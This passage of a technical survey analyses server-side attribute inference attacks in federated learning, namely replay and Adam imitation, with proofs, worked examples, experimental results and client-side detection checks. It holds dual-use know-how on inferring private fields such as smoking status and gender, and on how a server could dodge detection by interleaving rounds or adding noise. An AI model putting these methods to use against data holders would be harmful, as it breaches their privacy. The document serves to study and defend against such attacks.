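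Replay suits the loss comparison better than gradient matching. As the client nears its optimal local model, the loss on its records falls, but its updates also shrink towards zero, leaving less to match. Lyu and Chen found that updates from early rounds generally revealed more than those from later ones. Isolation still raised their attack's accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points for three of the six fields they tested. It added at most 3 points for the other three, two of which they already recovered perfectly without it. Diana and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding replay to gradient matching.

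The advantage of comparing losses may not extend to classification. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $z = \theta^p \cdot x^p + \theta[s]\,s$, where $\theta^p$ holds the weights of the known fields and $\theta[s]$ is the weight of the hidden one. For a person with label 1, the usual loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, which always falls as $z$ rises. If $\theta[s]$ is positive, the attacker answers $s = 1$ for everybody with label 1 and $s = 0$ for everybody with label 0, regardless of their other fields. Diana and colleagues saw much the same with neural networks on income data, where the attack classified high earners as men and low earners as women. In regression, a prediction can be too high or too low, so the other fields do affect the attacker's answer.

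The evidence for classification is mixed. Lyu and Chen, who worked only on classification, found that gradient matching mostly beat a group of simpler rules, one of which picked the value with the lowest final loss. Preliminary experiments by Diana and colleagues suggest the same. But Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, reported the opposite for a classifier trained on census records. They estimated the client's local model and compared its prediction for each candidate value with the label. This identified gender correctly 73% of the time, against 68% for gradient matching.

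### A lower bound for the loss comparison

For least squares, Diana and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let the hidden field be 0 or 1, and let $E$ be the model's mean squared error on the client's records when the true values are filled in. Then the loss comparison is right for a share of the records of at least

$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta[s]^2}$$

The proof is short. For record $i$, let $r_i = y_i - \theta^p \cdot x_i^p$ be the part of the target that the known fields leave unexplained. The model's true error on the record is $e_i = r_i - s_i\theta[s]$. With the wrong value filled in, the error is $e_i' = r_i - (1-s_i)\theta[s]$. The two differ by exactly $|\theta[s]|$, so

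$$|\theta[s]| = |e_i - e_i'| \le |e_i| + |e_i'|$$

The attacker chooses the wrong value only if $|e_i'| \le |e_i|$. In that case $|\theta[s]| \le 2|e_i|$, so $e_i^2 \ge \theta[s]^2/4$. The squared errors over all $n_c$ records add up to $n_c E$, so at most $4 n_c E/\theta[s]^2$ records can have an error that large. Dividing by $n_c$ gives the bound.

With $E = 0.05$ and $\theta[s] = 1$, the bound is $1 - 0.2$, or 80%. For 1,000 records, the squared errors add up to 50, and each mistake contributes at least 0.25, so there are at most 200 mistakes.

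The worst case requires the model to be exactly right for 800 people and off by exactly 0.5, in the direction that misleads the attacker, for the other 200. Real errors are usually more spread out. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same $E$, only about 1.3% of records have an error above 0.5 in the misleading direction, so the attacker's accuracy is nearly 99%.

But the 80% may also mean very little. If one person in five smokes, answering "non-smoker" for everybody is right 80% of the time without a model. The bound also drops to zero, and so guarantees nothing, once $E$ reaches $\theta[s]^2/4$.

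The attacker wants a low $E$ and a large $\theta[s]$. Replay lowers $E$ but does not necessarily make $\theta[s]$ large, because the optimal local model gives the field only as much weight as the client's data support. When Diana and colleagues trained linear models on census records, even the optimal local model identified gender less than 60% of the time.

Slow directions also make the attacker's inferences from replay less reliable. Suppose the optimal weight for the rare yes/no field in the earlier example is 1 and replay starts from 0. After ten rounds the weight is only 0.18. The attacker then infers that a person has the attribute whenever the rest of the model underestimates that person's target by more than 0.09. At the optimal weight, the underestimate would have to exceed 0.5.

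### When a passive server can recover the model anyway

For a linear model, the server may not have to tamper, because two honest rounds can reveal exactly the optimal local model that replay only approaches. If hospital A receives 1.0 and returns 0.6, then receives the honest average of 0.75 and returns 0.55, its pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2. The pseudo-gradient fell by 0.2 when the received model fell by 0.25, a slope of 0.8, so it reaches zero at $1.0 - 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, which is A's optimal local model.

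Driouich and colleagues proved the general result, and Diana and colleagues restate it. When the client uses its full dataset in every step, each exchange satisfies

$$\theta^t = W^{-1}\Delta_c^t + \theta_c^*, \qquad W = I - (I - \eta C)^K$$

The server knows $\theta^t$ and $\Delta_c^t$. If the model has $d$ weights, each exchange gives one linear equation per weight, with $d + 1$ unknowns: the $d$ entries in one row of $W^{-1}$ and one entry of $\theta_c^*$. So $d + 1$ exchanges are enough to solve for them. The server does not need the learning rate, the number of local steps or the number of records, provided they stay the same. The result requires that no input column be a linear combination of the others, since otherwise the optimal local model is not unique.

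The models the server sends must also differ enough to give independent equations. In honest training, they change less and less as the shared model converges, and small rounding errors then distort the solution. Diana and colleagues tested a model with 11 weights using 12 exchanges, each 20 rounds apart. The recovery was close but not exact, which they attributed to such numerical errors.

Minibatches make the equations noisy, so the server needs more exchanges. Diana and colleagues derive a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of exchanges. They assume, among other things, that the models the client receives do not depend on the random errors in its own earlier updates, which is nearly true in a large federation but not in a small one. Still, their passive attack worked well on linear models for the insurance and census data with minibatches of 32. The server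 had 300 rounds to choose from and tried ten million random sets of exchanges to find one that gave stable equations. Its attribute inference came within 0.1 percentage points of inference using the optimal local model.

Whether the server gains from replay therefore depends on how many rounds the client joins. The passive method needs more exchanges as the number of weights grows, and Diana and colleagues prove that no method can use substantially fewer in the worst case. The number of rounds replay takes depends on the spread of curvatures. In the example with the rare yes/no field, the model has two weights, so three honest exchanges with full-batch training would reveal the client's local model exactly, while replay needs 230 rounds to get within 1% of it. With thousands of weights and no very flat directions, replay would be quicker than the passive method. If a hospital joins every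 round of a small regression, a server that always follows the protocol could learn its local model, and the hospital could not detect this by checking the incoming models.

Neural networks are harder for a passive server to attack because the update is no longer a linear function of the model received. Driouich and colleagues replace the linear equations with a second neural network, which the attacker trains to predict the client's update from the model the client was sent. The attacker then searches for a model whose predicted update is as close to zero as possible, since a client that already has its optimal local model would not change it. They tested this on small networks, observing 100 of 1,000 rounds. The estimates were closer to the optimal local model than the client's last upload was, as measured by how similarly two models explain their predictions, but the gain was small on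 photographs of faces.

The attacker's network needs an input and an output that are each as long as the client's full list of weights, which would require a lot of computing resources for a large model. Diana and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier paper, did not use this approach for their neural networks. Their passive server used the client's last upload as its estimate of the local model.

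## Imitating the Adam optimiser on one client's updates

Replay has two weaknesses for the attacker. The client may recognise its own upload, and the model hardly moves in directions where the client's loss is nearly flat. Diana and colleagues propose a variant meant to avoid both. The server feeds the target's pseudo-gradients to the Adam optimiser as if they were gradients and sends the target the resulting model.

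### How Adam takes a step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimiser for ordinary training. For each weight, it keeps a moving average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly old gradients fade, and their usual values are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step, $m_1$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v_1$ is a thousandth of its square. Adam corrects this bias by dividing:

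$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

It then updates the weights:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, 0.001 by default, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In the first step, $\hat m_1$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 or −1 for any non-zero gradient. Each weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size. Later steps stay close to $\alpha$ while the gradient keeps its sign and rough size, and become smaller when the gradient shrinks or fluctuates. Kingma and Ba describe $\alpha$ as an approximate bound on how far a weight moves in one step.

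The scale of the gradient has no effect in later steps either. If all of a weight's gradients were 100 times larger, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ would both be 100 times larger and the step would be the same. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) suggests that Adam is best understood as a variant of sign gradient descent, a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. A client's learning rate mostly rescales its pseudo-gradients, so a malicious server doesn't need to know the learning rate.

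### The attack, round by round

The attack by Diana and colleagues has five steps:

1. The server takes the last model the client uploaded and calls it $\theta_c^a$.
2. In an attacked round, it sends $\theta_c^a$ to the client, which trains as usual and returns $\theta_c$.
3. The server computes the pseudo-gradient $\theta_c^a - \theta_c$ and updates the two moving averages.
4. It takes an Adam step from $\theta_c^a$. The result is the model it will send in the next attacked round.
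5. After the last attacked round, it keeps the final $\theta_c^a$ as its estimate of the client's optimal local model.

The Adam step starts from the model the server sent, and the client's reply determines only the direction and relative size of the step. If the server instead subtracted the whole pseudo-gradient from $\theta_c^a$, it would get $\theta_c$, the client's upload. Replay is therefore the same procedure with plain gradient descent in place of Adam and a server learning rate of 1. Both attacks need the client's individual upload, so working secure aggregation prevents them.

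The server need not attack in consecutive rounds. It can store $\theta_c^a$ and the averages, send the client the honest shared model for a while, and then resume. Diana and colleagues point out that this makes the attack harder to detect.

They give two reasons for preferring Adam to replay. One is that the client does not receive back exactly the model it sent, and so "cannot easily detect the attack". This is true from the second attacked round onwards. In the first, the published algorithm sends back the client's last upload unchanged, so a client that saved a copy would find an exact match. A server could easily avoid this by computing a first Adam step from the model it sent in the last honest round and the client's reply, both of which it already has. A client should therefore not rely on finding an exact match.

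Their other reason is that Adam is known to reduce the training error faster than stochastic gradient descent, though it also overfits the training data more. Overfitting suits this attacker, who is looking for the model that fits one client's records best. In the neural network tests of *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Adam also reduced the training objective faster than every alternative. But these results come from ordinary training, where Adam takes a step on every minibatch. The attacking server takes one step per round, and Diana and colleagues ran their main attacks for only 10 or 50 rounds. Whether Adam is faster over so few steps depends on the shape of the client's loss and on the step size.

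### Honest servers also use Adam

Reddi and colleagues proposed nearly the same update for honest training, under the name FedAdam. The server first averages the pseudo-gradients over the participating clients:

$$\bar\Delta^t = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\Delta_c^t$$

It then updates $m_t$ and $v_t$ with $\bar\Delta^t$ in place of $g_t$ and sends everyone

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta_s \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \tau}$$

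where $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate. The constant $\tau$ does the job of $\epsilon$ but is usually much larger, so weights with very small pseudo-gradients move less than they would under ordinary Adam. Apart from $\tau$ and the missing bias correction, Adam imitation is FedAdam with one participant.

An honest server has good reasons to use FedAdam. When Reddi and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts, accuracy was 25.2% with FedAdam and 19.5% with FedAvg. When they trained a model to predict a post's tags, the share of correct tags among its top five guesses was 65.8% with FedAdam and 30.0% with FedAvg. They attribute such gains to rare words. A word that few clients use produces almost no update in most rounds, so its $v_t$ stays small and the server takes a large step when the word appears. The same mechanism helps an attacker learn the weight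 of a field that is rarely filled in.

FedAdam is also easy to obtain. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, includes a version with bias correction, as Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedadam* (2025) shows. TensorFlow's federated learning library provides a bias-corrected Adam optimiser through *tff.learning.optimizers.build_adam*.

| Version | Step size | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Bias correction |
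|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingma and Ba, ordinary training | 0.001 by default | 0.9 | 0.999 | yes |
| Reddi and colleagues, honest server | 0.003 to 1, the best values on seven tasks | 0.9 | 0.99 | no |
| Flower Labs, honest server | 0.1 by default | 0.9 | 0.99 | yes |
| TensorFlow, general optimiser | chosen by the user | 0.9 | 0.999 | yes |
| Diana and colleagues, attack | tuned between 0.1 and 50 | tuned between 0.6 and 0.999 | tuned between 0.6 and 0.999 | yes |

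Because the ranges overlap, a client that sees Adam-like steps in the models it receives can conclude only that the server may be running Adam, which the server might already have disclosed.

FedAdam computes its moving averages from all the participants' pseudo-gradients, whereas Adam imitation uses only one client's. If that client has kept the models it received and returned, it knows these pseudo-gradients and can compute the steps Adam would take from them, then compare those steps with the models it received. The client has to guess $\alpha$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, but thousands of weights cannot match by chance when only these four values can be adjusted.

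The comparison is easiest after the first attacked round, when every weight should have moved by almost exactly the same amount, in the direction the client's own training had just moved it. This follows from the published algorithm, but nobody seems to have tested it as a detector. It would fail if one client dominated an honest federation, because the average would then be close to that client's update. A server could also prevent an exact match by adding a little noise.

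### Replay and Adam imitation on two weights

A small example, also derived from the algorithm rather than measured, shows where Adam imitation is faster than replay and where it is slower. Suppose a linear model has two weights, each 1 away from the client's optimum. The loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. In each round the client takes one step on its full dataset with a learning rate of 0.5. The server uses $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

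Under replay, each round multiplies the first distance by $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the second by $1 - 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.995$. Under Adam imitation, the pseudo-gradients in the first round are 0.5 and 0.005. Since Adam cancels the factor of 100 between them, both weights follow the same path.

| Attacked rounds | Replay, steep weight | Replay, flat weight | Adam imitation, both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
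| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.990 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.985 | 0.702 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.980 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.970 | 0.414 |

After six rounds, Adam imitation has covered more than half the distance along the flat weight, which would take replay 176 rounds. It is far behind replay along the steep weight, where replay had passed 0.414 by the second round. The steep weight dominates the training loss, so the loss at this point is higher under Adam imitation than under replay, even though the model as a whole is closer to the client's optimum.

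The models the client receives also look different. In the second attacked round, the client receives (0.9, 0.9) and returns (0.45, 0.8955), and the server then sends (0.8, 0.8). The server has undone most of the client's progress on the steep weight, much as averaging with other clients would, but has moved the flat weight more than twenty times as far as the client did, in the same direction.

Adam imitation can make a large difference to attribute inference. In the earlier example of a rare yes/no field, the field's weight follows the path in the table under Adam imitation with the settings used here, because the weight's pseudo-gradient is also proportional to its distance from the optimum. If the weight starts at 0 and its optimum is 1, it reaches 0.92 after ten rounds, compared with 0.18 under replay. The attacker's threshold for inferring the attribute is half the weight, so it is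 then 0.46, close to the correct 0.5.

Running more rounds does not always help. The average $m_t$ still contains the large early pseudo-gradients, which carry the weights past the optimum in the twelfth round. The weights are about 0.27 past it by the nineteenth round, and then they start to move back. A lower $\beta_1$ reduces the overshoot because the early pseudo-gradients fade from the average sooner.

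A server could also combine the two attacks. If it follows the six Adam rounds with five rounds of replay, the distances fall to 0.013 on the steep weight and 0.404 on the flat one. Eleven rounds of replay alone would leave distances of 0.0005 and 0.946. Diana and colleagues do not propose this combination, but the server would need no further information to use it, and a client looking for only one of the two patterns might miss it.

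### Correlated inputs

Adam did well on the flat direction because that direction was a single weight. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) explains that Adam rescales each weight separately, which evens out the curvature when the steep and flat directions coincide with individual weights. When those directions are mixtures of weights, every weight can have the same curvature, and rescaling them separately does not help. Scales other than Adam's would do little better.

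Mixtures arise when a client's inputs are correlated, as age and years of employment usually are. Suppose two inputs have equal mean squares and a correlation of 0.98, scaled so that the curvatures are again 1 and 0.01. Moving in the steep direction changes both weights together, while moving in the flat direction raises one and lowers the other. If the model starts at a distance of 1 in each direction, the pseudo-gradients for the two weights have the same sign and nearly the same size. Adam therefore moves both weights by almost the same amount, and the difference between them hardly changes. After six rounds with the same settings, the distances are about 0.19 in the steep direction and 0.999 in the flat one. Replay does better in both directions here, leaving distances of 0.016 and 0.970.

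*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) likewise notes that methods which act like sign descent depend strongly on the coordinate system, and discusses a known convergence rate for Adam on losses whose steep and flat directions are single weights. That rate replaces the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature with the number of weights plus one, if that number is smaller. In the two-weight example, 100 becomes 3. For a model with more weights than the curvature ratio, the rate gives Adam no advantage over gradient descent. However, the paper argues that existing rates are too pessimistic, so Adam may still be faster on such models.

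An attacker therefore has good reason to imitate Adam if he wants the weight of a rare field that is nearly uncorrelated with the others. He has less reason if the field is almost a copy of another, but then he could often infer it from the other field, which he already knows.

### Choosing the step size

The results depend heavily on $\alpha$. In the two-weight example with uncorrelated inputs, $\alpha = 0.01$ leaves both weights at 0.940 after six rounds, which is barely better than replay on the flat weight and far worse on the steep one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, both weights end 0.095 past the optimum, which is much closer than replay on the flat weight but still further away than replay on the steep one.

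In that example, both weights start equally far from the optimum. Adam corrects for differences in curvature but not in distance. If one weight has to move by 5 and the attacker has ten rounds, $\alpha$ must be around 0.5 or more. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that starts only 0.01 from its optimum would land 0.49 beyond it after the first step. No single $\alpha$ suits both weights, so the attacker has to compromise.

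For each client, Diana and colleagues used an automated search to try 50 combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and kept the one that gave the lowest training loss on that client's data. They searched $\alpha$ from 0.1, which is 100 times the usual default, to 50, at which a single round can move every weight by about 50. The range is probably this high because the models predict bills and incomes in unscaled dollars, which would also explain why the clients' own learning rates for the neural networks were only around one millionth.

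Researchers can run such a search because they simulate the clients. A real server does not hold the client's records, so it cannot compute the loss directly, and every trial would use up rounds with the client. If each trial ran the full 50-round attack, the search would take 2,500 rounds, whereas honest training in these experiments lasted 100. The measured accuracy of the tuned attack is therefore probably better than an attacker who had to guess the settings would achieve.

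The server could work around both obstacles, though no workaround is as good as the search. It could run the trials on simulated clients with similar data. In attribute inference, it already knows all but one field of each record, so it could estimate the loss by filling in its best guesses for the missing field. It could also track how the pseudo-gradients shrink as the client approaches its optimal local model, although their size mostly reflects the directions in which the loss is steep.

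The client may even report its training loss to the server. Flower's version of FedAdam collects metrics that clients return with their models and by default averages them, weighted by number of examples. If these metrics include training loss and the server can read each client's value, it can use that value for tuning. A request for training loss is not suspicious in itself, since Reddi and colleagues also used it to choose the settings for honest FedAdam. A client can still ask to have its loss securely aggregated with the others', so the server learns only the average.

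## What the experiments show about replay and Adam imitation

In Diana and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, Adam imitation revealed hidden fields far more accurately than replay. But they combined replay only with gradient matching and Adam imitation only with the loss comparison, so their results do not show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from Adam and how much from the inference method.

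### The set-up

The researchers simulated three federations. In "Medical", two clients share the 1,339 insurance records, divided at random, and the attacker infers who smokes. In "Income-L", ten clients hold 15,982 census records from Louisiana. In "Income-A", 51 clients, one for each US state and one for Puerto Rico, hold 332,900 census records. Both income models predict a person's income, and the attacker infers gender.

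Every client trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. In the main experiment, it made one pass over its records per round, in minibatches of 32. All clients joined all 100 rounds of honest training, and the active server then attacked for 10 or 50 more rounds. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds and measured the share of people whose hidden field the attacker inferred correctly.

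The success of gradient matching depends on which rounds the attacker uses. One version of the attacker chose the rounds where its guesses gave the highest cosine similarity. Another used an oracle, which no real attacker would have, to find the rounds that gave the most correct answers. For the loss comparison, the passive server used the client's last upload, and the active server used the model it built by imitating Adam. The researchers also applied the loss comparison to the client's optimal local model as a reference.

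| Models the server sends | Method of inference | Income-L (% correct) | Income-A (% correct) | Medical (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | gradient matching | 60.36 | 54.98 | 87.26 |
| Honest | gradient matching with oracle | 71.44 | 56.10 | 91.06 |
| Honest | loss comparison | 75.27 | 55.75 | 95.90 |
| Replay, 50 rounds | gradient matching | 60.24 | 53.36 | 87.26 |
| Replay, 10 rounds | gradient matching with oracle | 80.69 | 56.10 | 91.06 |
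| Replay, 50 rounds | gradient matching with oracle | 80.69 | 56.12 | 91.06 |
| Adam imitation, 10 rounds | loss comparison | 82.02 | 63.53 | 95.93 |
| Adam imitation, 50 rounds | loss comparison | 94.31 | 78.09 | 96.79 |
| Reference: optimal local model | loss comparison | 94.31 | 78.31 | 96.79 |

After 10 rounds on Income-L, Adam imitation was 1.33 points ahead of replay with the oracle. The standard deviations were 0.85 and 0.55 points over three runs, so this gap could be due to chance. After 50 rounds, Adam imitation had reached 94.31%, while replay was still at 80.69%.

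The oracle chose from a few fixed sets of rounds, such as the first tenth of the honest rounds or the first half of the attacked ones. Adding 40 attacked rounds did not change replay's score, so the most useful replayed rounds were probably among the first ten. This fits the earlier point that a client's updates shrink as it nears its optimal local model. On Medical, replay scored exactly the same as honest training, so the oracle apparently never chose the replayed rounds over the honest ones.

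Without the oracle, replay was 34 points behind Adam imitation on Income-L. About 20 of those points come from the attacker's poor choice of rounds, because he could have chosen rounds that would have given him 80.69%.

Tampering helped the attacker most on Income-A. The loss comparison on an honest client's last upload was only a little better than guessing there, and 50 rounds of Adam imitation added 22 points. On Medical, they added less than one point, or about 12 of the 1,339 people. The researchers divided the Medical records between the two clients at random, so the clients have similar data and honest training already brings each one close to its own optimum. A hospital whose data was similar to the other clients' would lose almost as much privacy to a passive server as to an active one.

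The paper does not report a score for an attacker who guesses the more common answer for everyone. Since most people do not smoke, that score could be high on Medical, so 96.79% may be less impressive than it looks.

On Income-L and Medical, the averages and standard deviations for Adam imitation match those of the reference to a hundredth of a point. This is surprising because the researchers describe the reference as the result of a separate, very long run of Adam. The two procedures may have produced models with nearly identical errors, or the researchers may have used whichever model fitted better as the reference. The paper does not explain the match.

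### The division of the Louisiana records

The high accuracy on Income-L depends partly on how the researchers divided the records. They put men with incomes above the median and women with incomes at or below it in one group, and the remaining men and women in another. They made the groups equal in size, swapped some records between them, and gave each group to five clients. In the main experiment, which they describe as 40% heterogeneous, they swapped 10% of the records.

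Under this procedure, about 90% of the records at five clients follow the rule "above-median income means a man", and about 90% at the other five follow the opposite rule. These percentages are derived from the published algorithm, not measured. An attacker who knew only which rule applied to a client could infer gender from income alone with about 90% accuracy. Adam imitation was less accurate than this after 10 rounds and about four percentage points more accurate after 50.

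The division also helps explain why isolating a client is so effective here. The two groups of clients have opposite patterns, so the shared model cannot fit either group well. Once the server stops averaging, the client's model can learn the client's own pattern, from which the attacker can learn which rule to use.

But this pattern can't explain the whole result. The experiments also included a version with no heterogeneity, in which the income rule would be right only half the time. At every level of heterogeneity, 50 rounds of Adam imitation beat gradient matching without the oracle by at least 30 points. The network must therefore also have overfitted, learning details of individual records. Income-A is better evidence about a real federation because its clients differ as actual states do.

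### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

Diana and colleagues varied the training conditions on Income-L. All the attacks became more accurate as the clients' data differed more, which they attribute to the stronger link between gender and income. The loss comparison on the last upload did slightly worse than gradient matching without the oracle when the clients were nearly uniform, but more than 20 points better when they were most heterogeneous.

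Larger minibatches slightly reduced the accuracy of the loss comparison. The researchers suggest this is because a client with larger minibatches takes fewer steps per round and so returns a less overfitted model. But they also raised the learning rate, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for minibatches of 32 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for minibatches of 1,024, so the experiment does not measure the effect of minibatch size alone.

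More passes over the data per round also made Adam imitation slightly less accurate. This may be mostly because the researchers shortened the attack in proportion, so a client that made five passes per round faced 10 attacked rounds instead of 50. With five passes, gradient matching on honest rounds fell to the level of guessing, and replay improved it considerably. Replay can therefore help gradient matching, even though it made little difference in most of the main results.

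Adam imitation worked slightly better when it started late in training, whereas gradient matching worked better when it started early. With a 50-round attack, Adam imitation was more than 12 points more accurate than gradient matching at every starting point. Its accuracy also rose with the number of attacked rounds, so a client that notices the attack early and stops taking part should reveal less.

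On Income-A, clients with fewer records were more vulnerable to every method. Gradient matching performed about as well as guessing for clients with more than 20,000 records. The cause is uncertain because clients of different sizes also represent different states. Driouich and colleagues isolated the effect of size in their passive attacks by drawing samples of different sizes from the same client. Across the sizes they tried, gradient matching fell from 76% to 62% on airline bookings, while the loss comparison on a reconstructed local model stayed roughly constant.

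### Linear models

For linear models, a passive server can find the optimal local model by solving equations, and Adam imitation gave no further advantage. Diana and colleagues trained these models for 300 rounds and attacked one randomly chosen client. They simplified the census fields and divided the Louisiana records among clients without heterogeneity, so the Income-L scores cannot be compared with those for neural networks.

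| Attack on a linear model | Income-L (% correct) | Income-A (% correct) | Medical (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, equations and loss comparison | 59.05 | 56.56 | 94.13 |
| Adam imitation, 10 rounds, and loss comparison | 57.99 | 56.44 | 90.47 |
| Adam imitation, 50 rounds, and loss comparison | 59.10 | 56.22 | 93.91 |
| Replay, 50 rounds, and gradient matching with oracle | 60.69 | 57.18 | 94.68 |
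| Reference: optimal local model and loss comparison | 59.10 | 56.56 | 94.13 |

After 10 rounds, Adam imitation was less accurate than the passive attack on all three datasets. On Medical, the standard deviation of its accuracy was more than five points. The passive server calculates the optimum directly from many honest rounds, while the active server approaches it from the client's last upload in ten steps. After 50 rounds, the accuracies of the two attacks were within 0.4 points of each other.

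Replay with gradient matching and the oracle scored highest on every dataset. It beat the loss comparison on the optimal local model, so this comparison is not an upper limit for other methods. The margins are small, and the oracle picked the best of several results after the fact, which favours gradient matching. Without the oracle, gradient matching did worse than Adam imitation after 50 rounds on all three datasets.

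### Two changes in one comparison

Diana and colleagues expected Adam to bring the server closer to the client's optimal local model than replay would in the same number of attacked rounds, and they write that their experiments confirm this. The experiments show that Adam imitation gets close, but not that it gets closer than replay, because the researchers never applied the loss comparison to a replayed model. This gap in the evidence is easiest to see in the Income-L results for neural networks, with 50 attacked rounds and the oracle for gradient matching.

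| Models the server sends | Gradient matching (% correct) | Loss comparison (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 71.44 | 75.27 |
| Replay | 80.69 | not tested |
| Adam imitation | not tested | 94.31 |

With the loss comparison, switching from honest models to Adam imitation adds 19 points. This is good evidence that an active server can learn more than a passive one, but replay might have produced some or all of the same gain.

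With honest models, switching from gradient matching to the loss comparison adds 3.8 points. With gradient matching, switching from honest models to replay adds 9.3. If these effects added up, replay with the loss comparison would reach about 84.5%, leaving about 10 points for Adam imitation. There is no strong reason to expect that, and the true figure could be higher because replay suits the loss comparison better than it suits gradient matching.

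It could also be lower, because replay relies only on the client's own small steps. An Income-L client has at most about 1,440 training records, or 45 minibatches. In 50 replayed rounds, it would take about 2,250 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half as many steps as it had already taken in honest training. In Adam imitation, the server also adds one step per round, and the researchers tuned the size of that step for each client. This and the example of rarely used fields make it plausible that Adam imitation is faster, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

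Driouich and colleagues provide indirect evidence by varying the model used in the loss comparison. Their neural network predicted the price of airline bookings, and the attacker tried to infer whether a journey was a round trip. The attacker was right 70.2% of the time using the client's last upload and 77.8% using the paper's passive reconstruction of the client's local model. Gradient matching was right 73.1% of the time. The loss comparison therefore depends heavily on how close the attacker gets to the optimal local model. It is still unknown whether replay gets close enough in 50 rounds.

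### Classification may reverse the ranking

Preliminary experiments by Diana and colleagues suggest that gradient matching beats the loss comparison in classification, partly because gradient matching itself works better there than in regression. In a test with four clients and census records, it inferred gender correctly 71% of the time when the model classified incomes as above or below $39,000. When the model predicted the income itself, accuracy fell to 50% once a client had more than 256 records.

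The closest published test of replay with the loss comparison also uses classification. The simpler rules that Lyu and Chen applied to an isolated client's models included some that compared losses. On the shopping records where gradient matching fell from 100% to 83% as the dataset grew, the best result from these rules was 66% with both 50 and 1,000 records.

Driouich and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their passive attacks on classifiers. Besides the census result described earlier, the loss comparison scored 71.1% on a synthetic dataset, compared with 66.3% for gradient matching. *A Novel Model-Based Attribute Inference Attack in Federated Learning*, from the same research group, also reports that the loss comparison works well for regression and classification.

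The choice of loss does not explain the disagreement over census records. Driouich and colleagues used the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label, whereas Diana and colleagues explain their finding using the usual logarithmic loss. With two classes, both losses fall whenever the model gives the true label a higher probability, so the attacker picks the same value either way. The experiments used different networks and divided the data differently, and either difference might matter. A client that trains a classifier therefore cannot assume that the loss comparison will fail against it.

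### The missing experiment

Later work does not appear to have repeated the comparison. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* appeared in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, and its first author then studied crafted weights. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) uses them to reconstruct whole records, and Diana and colleagues added a way to verify the results in 2026. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) tracks the gradients of the network's last layer over several rounds and infers a hidden field by comparing the gradients that each candidate value would produce. It allows for malicious servers, so its method could be a third to test with replay and Adam imitation.

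Testing the loss comparison under replay would take little new work. Diana and colleagues already had to generate replayed models to test gradient matching. If they kept those models, they could apply the loss comparison to them without further training. Their code is public, so others could also rerun the experiment.

A full test would save the state of the federation after 100 honest rounds and continue from it in three ways: more honest training, replay and Adam imitation. The honest continuation matters because the published passive attacks stop at round 100, while the active ones benefit from up to 50 more rounds of training. All three continuations should use the same random seeds and minibatch order. After every round, the researchers would apply gradient matching and the loss comparison, and measure the model's loss on the client's records.

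The test should also separate the effect of Adam from the effect of tuning. Replay uses a server learning rate of 1, but a server could choose a larger rate to move further in the direction of the client's update. If Adam imitation gets 50 trials to find good settings, plain gradient descent should get 50 to find a good rate. In a second set of runs, the server should choose all settings on simulated clients, without using the target's training loss. It should likewise choose the rounds for gradient matching without the oracle.

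If replay then worked nearly as well as Adam imitation, Adam would mainly help the attacker avoid an exact match with the client's last upload. If replay still worked much less well, a client that checks only for exact matches would miss the more dangerous attack.

Diana and colleagues did not measure detection in any of their experiments. Their simulated clients trained on whatever they received, and the paper reports neither how far the malicious models lay from honest ones nor how often a check would raise a false alarm. The server attacked in one unbroken block after honest training had ended, so the accuracy figures may not apply to an attack spread over separate rounds, which would be harder to notice. *Poison to Detect* (2025) does address how to detect a server that makes a chosen client's model overfit, the effect that both replay and Adam imitation aim for.

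## Checks a client can run on its own records

In describing their record-reconstruction attack, Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply the weights they receive "without verification". But a client can check for replay and Adam imitation in five ways without the server's help. The checks and their figures below are derived from the published algorithms, not from measurements. Nobody appears to have run these checks against either attack, so their false positive rates are unknown. The table lists the checks roughly in order of the resources they require.

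| Check | What the client keeps | Extra work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | a short fingerprint of every upload | one pass over the weights |
| Equal step | the last model received and the last upload | one pass over the weights |
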